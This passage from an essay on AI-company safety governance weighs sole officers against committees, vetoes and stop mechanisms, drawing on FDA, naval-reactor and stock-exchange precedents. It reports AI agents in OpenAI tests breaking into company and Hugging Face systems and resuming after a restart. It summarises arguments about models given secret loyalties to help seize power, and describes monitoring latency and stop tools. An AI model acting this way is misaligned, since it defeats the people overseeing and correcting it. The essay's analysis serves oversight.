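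Founders had the clearest effect. After allowing for industry, size, age and several other factors, Adams and colleagues found that the returns of a company run by its founder differed from the market prediction by 18.5% more in a typical month and varied about 22% more over time. Being the only manager on the board increased the monthly difference by 4.6%, while holding several titles made no clear difference by itself. All three kinds of power were associated with more variable share returns in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, but none were in tightly constrained industries. Frontier AI is surely an industry where managers have a lot of freedom.

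Companies run by their founders might be volatile for other reasons. To check, Adams and colleagues used the number of founders each company had and whether they had died before the period began. A dead founder can't be chief executive, and the death shouldn't otherwise make the shares more erratic years later. The effect of having a founder as chief executive was larger under this test, which suggests that power causes some of the variation.

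One study found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average. That might satisfy an investor who owns shares in many companies, since the best results make up for the worst, but it is less reassuring when the bad result is a catastrophe. Suppose four of a company's five senior people would accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from a release, and the fifth would accept 5%. If the company picks one of them at random as its sole officer, the highest risk it will accept is 1.08% on average. If the five vote, the majority won't accept more than 0.1%. An unusually cautious officer can't balance out a reckless one, because the risk can't fall below zero.

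Bris and Zargari concluded that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns, according to Board Agenda (2021). This is a reason not to credit a leader with everything a company does. But a chief executive can have the final say on whether an AI model is released, even though many of the things that affect the share price are outside their control.

Jiaqi Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, found that boards dismiss powerful chief executives less often in uncertain times, apparently because these leaders perform better in such periods. They may act faster and share more information with the board. Research on acquisitions has also found a narrower range of results under powerful chief executives. So concentrated power doesn't always produce extreme outcomes, and it may be an advantage in an emergency.

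### Pressure and private interest

A safety officer who reports to the chief executive is easy to pressure. One conversation about the officer's future may be enough. A committee is harder to pressure, though perhaps not by much. If its members would refuse a release by 3 votes to 2, the chief executive has to change only one mind. The committee's larger advantage is that more people may learn of the pressure, and any of them could tell the board.

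An officer whose shares would gain $2 million from a launch has a financial reason to approve it. A committee reduces this problem only if its members have different interests, for example if it includes an outsider who owns no shares. Five executives with similar shares would all have the same reason to approve. A committee can also excuse a member who has a conflict of interest, such as an investment in a customer waiting for the model, and decide without them. A sole officer with such a conflict needs a deputy who can take over the decision.

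### Deliberate abuse of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Would-be dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. If AI systems can do the same work, human refusal matters much less.

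Davidson and colleagues worry especially about three ways a few people could use AI to gain power. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law or the institution. Someone could also give a system a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anyone else has a defence.

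This argument concerns systems more capable and more widely trusted than any that have existed, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely its scenario is. Rival developers, courts and armed forces would presumably resist. But the argument's basic point about cooperation is strong, and OpenAI's history illustrates it. In November 2023 about 700 people could overturn the board's decision because the company couldn't function without them. A developer whose models did most of its research would have much less reason to listen to its staff, whichever side they took.

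A person with sole authority over internal use could give a few allies a powerful model with its safeguards off, and outsiders might never find out. A leader who wanted exclusive access to a model could also refuse to release it, and anyone who judged officers only by how many releases they had blocked would mistake this for caution. The officer who can block a public release therefore shouldn't also decide alone who inside the company gets to use the model.

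A committee makes such an abuse harder because a leader would need to recruit, deceive or bypass its members. But to detect a secret loyalty in a model, the company would need people with the access and skill to examine the model and its training, not just a committee to discuss it. A committee of five insiders would also still leave control of the best models with a very small group.

### Committees chosen by the same leader

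Sceptics reasonably object that a committee adds little protection if the leader picks its members, as OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate does for its Safety Advisory Group. Suppose a leader asks for something improper, and each of five independently chosen members has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the leader has picked members for loyalty and each has only a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses falls to 23%.

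The drop to 23% is large, although a 23% chance that at least one committee member refuses is still better than the 5% chance with a single loyal officer. The 23% figure assumes that members decide independently, which people chosen for the same loyalty probably wouldn't do. One refusal helps only if the member can block the decision or is prepared to report it.

Evidence from ordinary companies counts slightly against the sceptics. Adams and colleagues found no connection between how much results varied and whether the chief executive helped to choose the directors. They suggest that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information however they were appointed. Chief executives may also influence nominations without sitting on the nominating committee, and the comparison would miss that influence. Yet share returns were steadier when a second manager sat on the board, even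 though such managers normally work for the chief executive. Someone who knows what is happening inside the company may be a better check than an independent director who doesn't.

### Rickover and Naval Reactors

The strongest example in favour of one officer is the programme that builds and oversees the US Navy's nuclear reactors, which has an excellent safety record. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led it for more than three decades, wrote that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual", in a passage reproduced in Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*. He believed that people who delegated responsibility still held it.

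Rickover complained that in other organisations it was hard to find out who had made a decision. Proceedings published by DASA, an American military agency concerned with nuclear weapons, quote him on eleven cases before a Senate subcommittee in which "everyone was hiding behind someone else" and days of digging failed to identify the person responsible.

Rickover's theory is more compatible with committees than it sounds, because he also thought that sharing responsibility doesn't reduce one's own portion. If he was right, each of five people who sign for a release is as responsible as a sole officer would be. His better argument for a single officer is that investigators can identify that person.

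Even Rickover could lose his job. In January 1982 he told Congress that the Secretary of the Navy had just said he wanted Rickover's "termination" within three to six months. On 1 February, President Reagan signed an order that gives later directors considerable protection (Reagan Library, 1982). The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps that order in force until it is changed by law, so a president can't withdraw it alone.

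The director of Naval Reactors heads the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, and serves for eight years. The two secretaries can end the term early only if they both agree. The director has bosses in both departments but can also go directly to either secretary. The term has worked roughly as intended. Admiral Frank Caldwell held the post from August 2015 until January 2024 (Randall, 2024, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*).

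The Navy's reactor director controls most of what makes a reactor safe, including its design, construction and repair, the training of its operators and the rules they follow. This puts the people who build reactors and the people who judge their safety under the same boss, which AI companies would be unwise to copy. The director doesn't have to compete with rivals to bring a reactor to market. Reactor physics is also much better understood than the behaviour of a new AI model, and years of routine operation show whether the director's rules work.

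An AI company could give its safety officer similar protections fairly easily. It could name a deputy in advance, let only the board remove the officer, and have the officer report to the board instead of the chief executive, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Eight years would be a very long term in this industry, but a single term of three or four years, with no reappointment, would give the officer less reason to please the people who would otherwise decide on renewal.

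These protections could also keep an incompetent or abusive officer in the job. The board should be able to dismiss the officer early for serious misconduct or clear inability to do the job, but not for refusing a release. It should have to give written reasons and hear the officer's reply before the dismissal takes effect. If it suspects abuse, it should be able to suspend the officer at once and let the deputy decide in the meantime.

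## How can authority be divided between an officer and a committee?

A company can give an officer and a committee different roles in the same decision. The committee can advise the officer, who decides, or the committee can hold a veto. The company can also require two signatures, make the officer explain any override in writing, or send disagreements to the board. The choice matters mainly when the officer and the committee disagree.

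### Advice that the decider can reject

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides unusually good public evidence on advisory committees. Before deciding on a drug, the agency can ask a panel of outside experts to discuss the evidence, normally in public, and vote. The vote isn't binding, so the decision remains with FDA officials.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from its committee's recommendation 22% of the time. It was more restrictive than the committee in three quarters of those cases and more permissive in the rest, or about one in eighteen of all the meetings. It was also more likely to depart from a divided committee than from a largely united one, which makes sense if officials treat the vote as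 evidence. Media coverage and committee members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference.

A later study seems to show the opposite. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found 25 disagreements between the FDA and its committees over new drugs. In 20 of them, the FDA approved a drug that the committee had voted against.

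The main reason for the difference is how long the researchers waited. Daval and colleagues' own data show 30 disagreements over new drugs one year after the votes. In 22 of them, the FDA hadn't approved a drug that its committee supported. The FDA approved most of those drugs later. It also approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted down, typically about two years after the vote, when there may have been new evidence. Many apparent overrides were therefore delays or later reconsiderations. An AI company that counts its overrides should record whether new evidence arrived after the committee's vote and, if it did, consult the committee again, which the FDA rarely did.

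The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes, but this doesn't show how much influence the committees had. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, correctly predicted what it would do anyway, or been convened in a way that favoured the decision it wanted. The FDA also asked for advice less often, holding 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. The drop may have innocent causes, such as the cost of meetings and the pandemic, but a decision-maker who chooses when to consult a committee can avoid overriding it by not asking.

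### Aducanumab

The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows how a decider can get around an advisory committee it has consulted. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that the drug wouldn't work. Biogen later concluded that one trial had succeeded, with patients on the high dose declining 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial found no benefit.

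In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee to review the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Ten of the eleven members voted against the drug and one was uncertain, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. The FDA's own statisticians also had doubts. After a council of FDA experts gave unfavourable feedback on a normal approval in April 2021, the agency switched to accelerated approval, which it granted two months later. The FDA can base accelerated approval on an indirect sign that a drug is likely to help. It relied on evidence that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

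Heidebrink and Paulson (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, note that the FDA hadn't asked its advisory committee whether removing amyloid was good enough evidence to approve the drug. The committee had never considered that argument, and three of its members resigned.

Another problem was that the committee received a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had written together over several months. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, found that the document didn't adequately represent the disagreement inside the FDA. The advisory committee still voted no, but if the evidence were more evenly balanced, a briefing like this could easily change the result.

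Removing amyloid was a plausible basis for approval, since a similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed patients' decline in a large trial. But other drugs had removed amyloid without clearly helping anyone, and the advisers could have discussed this if the FDA had asked. Several large hospital systems declined to offer aducanumab, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered it only for patients in trials. A study meant to follow people taking the drug had enrolled 29 people when Biogen ended it.

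An AI company could easily repeat this. Suppose its safety committee advises against a release because the filter is too weak, and the chief executive approves the release anyway because rivals' models are already just as dangerous. The chief executive has then overridden the committee without hearing its view of the argument that decided the matter. A simple rule that the committee votes again if the grounds for a decision change after its vote would prevent this. The committee should also be able to get evidence directly from the testers.

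### Overrides with written reasons

Companies that want the officer to keep the final say, but want overrides to be harder to hide, can require a written record of the objections and the officer's reasons, much as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

The FDA's treatment of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is a good example. Duchenne is an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles and mostly affects boys. In 2023 the FDA granted Elevidys accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk. The manufacturer, Sarepta, then asked the FDA to approve much wider use, although its latest trial, in 125 boys, had failed its main test. Treated boys improved by 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been chance. The treated boys did better on some secondary tests, such as getting up from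 the floor, which they did 0.64 seconds faster.

Three FDA review teams and two senior officials recommended rejecting Sarepta's application, according to BioPharma Dive. Singer and Wang (2024), in *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum*, objected that Sarepta hadn't planned in advance how to allow for running so many tests, so they couldn't reliably tell a real effect from luck. If a company makes ten independent comparisons, a useless drug has a 40% chance of producing at least one result that looks significant.

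Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled his staff reviewers in June 2024. He explained why in the eleven-page *Center Director Decisional Memo*. He acknowledged that the main test had failed but found the secondary results compelling, and argued that the biology made a benefit plausible and that the patients had few other options. He agreed with the reviewers about safety. Readers can compare his memo with the reviewers' document to see exactly where they disagreed.

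A year later the FDA reported that two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. In November 2025 it withdrew approval for patients who can't walk and added a prominent warning for the rest (FDA, 2025).

The argument was about whether Elevidys worked, so the deaths don't show that the reviewers were right. Both sides had relied on the same safety data, which covered only eight patients who couldn't walk. Even if a treatment kills one patient in ten, there is a 43% chance that none of the first eight will die. Rejecting the application would have kept Elevidys off the market for boys who couldn't walk, but mostly because the reviewers doubted that it worked. Written reasons tend to focus on the disputed question, so an officer who overrides a committee should also write down what everyone agrees on and how much evidence there is for it.

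Officials can also override their staff to hold a product back. In February 2026 Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine that the company had tested in a trial of more than 40,000 people. Prasad objected that the trial hadn't compared it with a vaccine recommended for people over 65. The FDA had told Moderna in writing that a standard vaccine would be an acceptable comparison. CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna's application* relays reporting by STAT that Prasad had overruled career scientists who were ready to begin a review. The US health department disputed this and said staff had reached a range of conclusions.

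Moderna protested publicly, and the FDA reversed itself in about a week (Neergaard, 2026, *FDA backtracks and agrees to review Moderna mRNA flu vaccine*). The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August after a unanimous vote by its advisory committee, according to ConsultantLive. Prasad's objection still had some effect, because the FDA granted only accelerated approval for people over 65 and Moderna had agreed to do a further study.

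Moderna had the money and the motive to fight what it saw as a false alarm. An AI company's product team would do the same if an officer blocked a release. The people a dangerous release might harm have no such advocate and probably wouldn't know about the decision. Written reasons are therefore most valuable when an officer releases a model against advice. They show who is responsible and what that person knew, but they don't stop a determined officer from making a bad decision.

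### Two signatures

Requiring two approvals can stop a dangerous release that a sole officer would allow. In the earlier calculations, each reviewer flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve a release, a dangerous model gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a sole officer. But the company also blocks 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of safe models, compared with 10% for a sole officer.

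The company therefore accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. If 3% of models are too dangerous, as in the invented company, this trade is worthwhile when a miss is at least about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Both groups of executives in that company should accept it, though those who put the ratio at 19 would be nearly indifferent.

Dual approval can also catch more dangerous models than a single careful officer would, even if sharing responsibility makes each signatory less careful. If the careful officer has an 80% chance of spotting a dangerous model, each signatory's chance could fall to about 55% before the pair missed as many.

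Requiring two signatures is much less robust if one signatory follows the other. Suppose the signatories are a chief executive and a safety officer whose job depends on the chief executive. If the officer always makes the same decision as the chief executive, the company misses 20% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones, just as it would with one signatory. If the officer follows the chief executive half the time and judges independently the other half, those rates are 12% and 14.5%.

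Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the two signers honestly agree or one is obeying the other, because the signed forms would look the same. A company that uses dual approval, as Anthropic does, could make the second signature more meaningful by having the safety officer write and date a verdict before learning the chief executive's. Over several years, the board could then check whether their initial verdicts ever differed. The protections against dismissal described earlier would matter just as much, because an officer who expects to be replaced for disagreeing could guess the chief executive's verdict and match it.

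Nor does dual approval help when both signatories rely on the same flawed test report.

### Which way should overrides be allowed?

A committee veto works like dual approval with the committee as one of the signatories. The officer can refuse a release that the committee supports, but can't approve one that the committee opposes. The company could instead let the officer release a model against the committee's advice, but require the officer to accept any recommendation to release.

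The table compares these rules, assuming that the officer and five committee members are reviewers of the same quality as before and judge independently. It also assumes that the committee decides by majority and that its vote doesn't change the officer's mind.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer can override in both directions** | 20% | 10% |
| **Officer can override only to release** | 25% | 0.1% |
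| **Officer can override only to refuse (committee veto)** | 1.2% | 11% |
| **Two independent signatures** | 4% | 19% |
| **Committee decides alone** | 5.8% | 0.9% |

An officer who overrides the committee at every disagreement does exactly as well as an officer with no committee, so an advisory committee helps only when it changes the officer's mind. An officer who overrides the committee only to release models it would block does worse than an officer with no committee, because a dangerous model is then released if either the committee or the officer misses the danger.

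At a company under commercial pressure, a chief executive has little reason to question a recommendation to release and a strong reason to question a refusal. Counting overrides wouldn't show whether they mostly favor release, so the company should also record the direction of each one.

The committee veto looks much better here than the officer or the committee alone, with a miss rate of 1.2%. But this result depends heavily on the six people judging independently. If they all follow one common signal half the time, as in the earlier example, the miss rate rises to about 11%. A veto is also less effective if the chief executive picks the committee's members, and it lets the committee block a release by never voting. OpenAI deals with stalling by letting its chief executive decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A safer rule would set a deadline and send the case to the board if the committee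 missed it.

### Sending disagreements to the board

A company could automatically send every disagreement between the officer and the committee to the board, so that nobody has to decide whether to complain about a superior. At NASA, the two officials who opposed the 2006 shuttle launch could have appealed but didn't, and a junior employee at an AI company would probably find it harder to appeal than they did.

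The board's workload would be manageable. The officer and committee in the table would disagree about 11% of the time if 3% of models were too dangerous to release. A company that makes six release decisions a year would therefore send its board roughly two disagreements every three years.

Because about 94% of the models referred to the board would be safe, the board might get used to false alarms and begin to approve referrals without much thought, even though a referred model is twice as likely to be dangerous as an average one. The board would also never see a dangerous model that both the officer and the committee had missed. And since its members work part-time and get much of their information from executives, it might side with the chief executive.

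Automatic referral also gives people a reason to avoid disagreeing in writing. If a chief executive doesn't want the board involved, the easiest solution is to persuade the committee before it votes. Sealed verdicts would also help prevent this.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest a different trigger. They think Anthropic could commit to getting board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which they say would be a relatively small burden. This rule doesn't depend on anyone having objected, so the board would also review cases in which everyone below it agreed. The board would still need to hear from the testers directly, or it would only be approving the same report. Someone would also have to decide whether a model had reached the level, and that person could keep a model from the board by judging that it hadn't.

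### What AI governance researchers recommend

Researchers have mostly recommended that AI companies have both an officer and committees. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. On average, the 51 who responded agreed with every practice, including appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a board risk committee.

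That survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most companies' safety frameworks. It also asked about each practice separately, so a respondent could support both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee without saying which should prevail if they disagreed about a release.

Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier addressed that question more directly in a paper on how to design an AI ethics board, also from 2023. They treated the design as a set of choices about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources, including whether its decisions bind the company. The company has to consider these choices together. A board with binding powers but no staff, for example, would have to rely on the company's own account of the model it was judging.

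Siméon Campos and colleagues' 2025 risk management framework borrows more from older high-risk industries. It calls for companies to specify who does what and who verifies how they do it. Stelling and colleagues scored their twelve companies on criteria from this framework, which divide governance into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, and board oversight, among other things. Campos is one of their co-authors, so their use of the framework isn't independent support for it.

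Few companies had written down much of this structure. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Yet a company that copied the best existing practice on each governance criterion would score 75%, while the median was 20%. The gap was larger than in any other part of risk management, perhaps because companies can copy governance from other industries but still have to invent many of the tests and safeguards. Governance should therefore be one of the easier parts to improve.

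The European Code of Practice separates similar roles into four responsibilities. In the invented company, the head of the team that builds the model might own its risks and manage them day to day. The chief risk officer would monitor that work, a board committee would oversee it and an internal auditor would check it. A company could divide the work this way and still use almost any of the rules in the table.

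These recommendations all rest on expert opinion and analogy with other industries. They give good reasons to separate the person who manages a risk from the people who check the work, but they don't compare how well dual approval, a committee veto and an advisory committee perform. The same reasons suggest that if a company's chief risk officer makes the final decision, someone else should do the monitoring, so that the officer isn't checking the consequences of their own approvals.

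## Should stopping need the same authority as going ahead?

Most arrangements compared so far make a release harder by adding people who must agree to it. A company that applies the same rules to stopping makes stopping harder too, because one reluctant signatory can keep a training run going. A wrong halt usually wastes time and money, while a wrong start can do irreversible harm, so it makes sense to let one person stop what several had to approve. The case for this is weaker when a halt would last for weeks or when other people depend on the system.

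### How sure does someone need to be?

Suppose a researcher sees a sign of trouble in a training run. Let *p* be the probability that the trouble is real, *M* the harm that a halt would prevent, and *H* the cost of the halt. Halting costs the company *H* whether or not the trouble is real, and carrying on has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, so the researcher should stop the run if *p* is greater than *H* / *M*. If a day's pause costs $5 million and the harm would be $10 billion, the cut-off is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

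If someone stops a run whenever there is a 1% chance of danger, 99 out of 100 stops will be false alarms, but each will still have been the right decision. If a company treats those false alarms as bad judgement, soon nobody there will be willing to raise an alarm.

The time lost to false alarms also depends on how many people can stop a run and how long each stop lasts. If 200 researchers can stop a run and each does so wrongly once in ten years, the company has 20 false alarms a year. The run loses 40 hours a year if each stop lasts two hours, but 40 weeks if each lasts two weeks. One person should therefore be able to start a halt, but others should review it quickly. The run should stay stopped until they decide, and if they miss their deadline, the case should go to someone more senior.

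One person with the power to pause a run could still block it permanently by pausing it again each time it resumed. A company can prevent this by requiring a second person to agree to any further pause based on the same evidence.

### Cords, reactors and stock exchanges

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to stop production. The worker doesn't need permission and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues stress, nobody may punish them for it. Pulling the cord calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station.

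Other carmakers copied the cord without getting the same results. The BBC reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, compared with twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. The BBC attributed the difference to mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

Nuclear power separates stopping from starting more formally. A licensed operator in an American control room can shut down the reactor without asking the plant's management, but restarting it takes a review. The review matters because a shutdown can hide a fault, as happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983 the automatic shutdown system failed there, and an operator shut down the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that the system had also failed three days earlier, which nobody had noticed because the operators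 had shut down the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards told plants to have a procedure for finding the cause of a shutdown before restarting the reactor.

Stock exchanges go further and take the decision away from people. In the US, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% the market closes until the next day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020. Exchanges and other market participants later reviewed them and concluded that they had worked as intended.

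China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in share prices paused trading and a 7% move ended it for the day. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before the second limit ended trading, and the regulator suspended the rules. An AI company should expect something similar near its own thresholds, because a team whose model is close to one has a reason to test it less thoroughly or to finish a training run before the next evaluation.

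People seem to underuse the power to stop more often than they abuse it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, such as when the aircraft is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, found that crews did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Nearly all the others landed safely, which probably taught crews that they could ignore the rule.

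### When a halt does harm

Turning something off is sometimes the more dangerous choice. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to cool the reactor. The operators rightly had the power to shut down the reactor, but they also had control of its cooling. They misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

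AI companies may soon face the same distinction. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. A general halt that also switches off the models guarding the company's systems could help an attacker, so the company needs to decide in advance which systems keep running.

Customers can depend on a model too. Suppose a hospital uses one to decide which scans a radiologist should read first, and an employee at the developer switches it off at three in the morning. Urgent scans then wait in the queue, so *H* may include deaths. For a model like this, one employee should be able to take smaller steps alone, such as disabling a dangerous feature or switching customers back to the previous version. Withdrawing the model completely could require approval from a second person on call, but the first could go ahead alone if nobody answers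 within a set time.

A long pause in training also lets less careful rivals get ahead. That disadvantage builds up over weeks, so it is a reason to review long halts but not to obstruct short ones.

### OpenAI's rules for urgent decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fast-track rule for rare cases when a risk of severe harm develops quickly. The company can ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to process a report urgently, and SAG's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the chief executive or a delegate. The rule speeds up the advice but doesn't let the chair stop anything if the chief executive disagrees or can't be reached.

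OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" prevents SAG from delaying a decision by withholding its view. This makes sense for an emergency halt, but waiting a few days for advice before a release usually does little harm. OpenAI could therefore let the chief executive act without SAG only when the decision is to stop or restrict a model.

### The early signs of May 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI restarted tests after a partial clean-up, and within days the agents resumed some of the same behaviour.

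The engineers saw no reason to stop the tests, so the power to stop them would have been of little use. They would have needed a rule that unexplained traffic is itself a reason to pause. The restart more closely resembles the problem at Salem, because the company had removed a symptom without fully understanding the cause.

OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Someone had in effect decided months earlier that this model didn't need monitoring.

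OpenAI's August rule is much better because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas the engineers who worried about Columbia had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. Under the rule, the safety, security and research teams should pause an activity unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. But when three teams get the same alert, each may wait for another to act. Naming one person on each shift who must make the decision would help.

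### Who ordered the pauses?

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what work could resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

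OpenAI's announcement does not name anyone who ordered these pauses. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Sam Altman announced the slowdown and said it would affect later releases, though he still expected new models soon. He also told the journalist Alex Heath, as quoted by the blog thezvi, "I think it is a good time to slow down." Altman has the final say under OpenAI's framework, so he probably approved the two-week pause, but the first halt could equally have come from security staff acting on their own. It is also unclear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

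The slowdown came while OpenAI was under commercial pressure. 刘 reports that the company's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion, and that investors were disappointed. Some commenters still suspected that the slowdown was a marketing tactic or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The commercial pressure makes a marketing tactic less likely, but outsiders can't rule out a bad training run. They could judge a pause more easily if the company had published the condition for it beforehand.

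### Faster than a committee can meet

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central tool for tracking and stopping the models running across the company's research systems. The tool halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the tool fails, the models stop too, which is the right default for research.

The 35 seconds begin only once someone has decided to use the tool, so who may use it matters a great deal. The obvious candidates are the safety, security and research teams that must respond to alerts. A security engineer on the night shift should be able to use it without phoning a manager. Most of the delay comes before that decision. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to respond, so an agent could keep working for about an hour.

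Research inside an AI company also produces too many decisions for an officer or a committee to make one by one. If AI agents start 400 research jobs a day and the safety committee meets once a week, there are 2,800 new jobs by each meeting. An accountable officer who spent one minute on each would need about 47 hours a week. The officer and the committee therefore both have to work through rules that staff or software apply.

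Those rules must also cover who can resume the work. In July OpenAI described a monitor for long-running AI agents that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the session continue if the alarm was false. This is sensible for minor problems, since users would quickly tire of asking a committee. But the user wants the task finished, and so may dismiss the warning too readily. If an agent seems to have crossed a serious security boundary, someone with no stake in the task should decide whether it resumes.

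Companies could eventually build entire models faster than people can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build and to check a system. If a company built a new model every four weeks and needed six weeks to check each one, it would build 13 in a year and finish checking eight. Unless it left the unchecked models unused, it would have to build more slowly, check faster or check less thoroughly.

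### Rules agreed beforehand

A pre-agreed trigger is a condition that requires a halt whenever the evidence meets it. It works quickly and doesn't depend on one employee having the nerve to stop an expensive project. It also helps a chief executive resist pressure from investors, who can see that the company made the commitment before it knew the costs.

The main objection is that triggers only move the judgement to whoever defines them, and the Preparedness Framework gives this some support. One sign of a Critical capability in AI research is that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (for example, four weeks). If confirming this took three months, the company could build about three more generations of models before the trigger required a halt. The alternative sign, an AI agent that is superhuman at research, could appear earlier,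 but people would argue about whether a model qualified.

Ending a halt also takes judgement, because someone has to specify which safeguards are adequate. In August OpenAI allowed some Astra training to continue under its new, stricter controls. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI wrote both the trigger for the halt and the conditions for lifting it.

Triggers are still worth having, although the objection is correct. People who write a rule months ahead don't have a particular launch at stake, and they needn't be the people who later apply it. A committee has time to debate a threshold and notice what one expert would miss, and a single person on duty can then act on it within minutes. Loosening a trigger should require the board's approval, and nobody should be able to do it during a run that the trigger covers.

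Companies also need to practise stopping. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework, preferring to have testers attack its safeguards continuously. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. OpenAI has since used several of its stops in real incidents, but a drill could test what those incidents may not have, such as whether a junior engineer would halt the company's most important training run while a senior researcher insisted the alarm was false.
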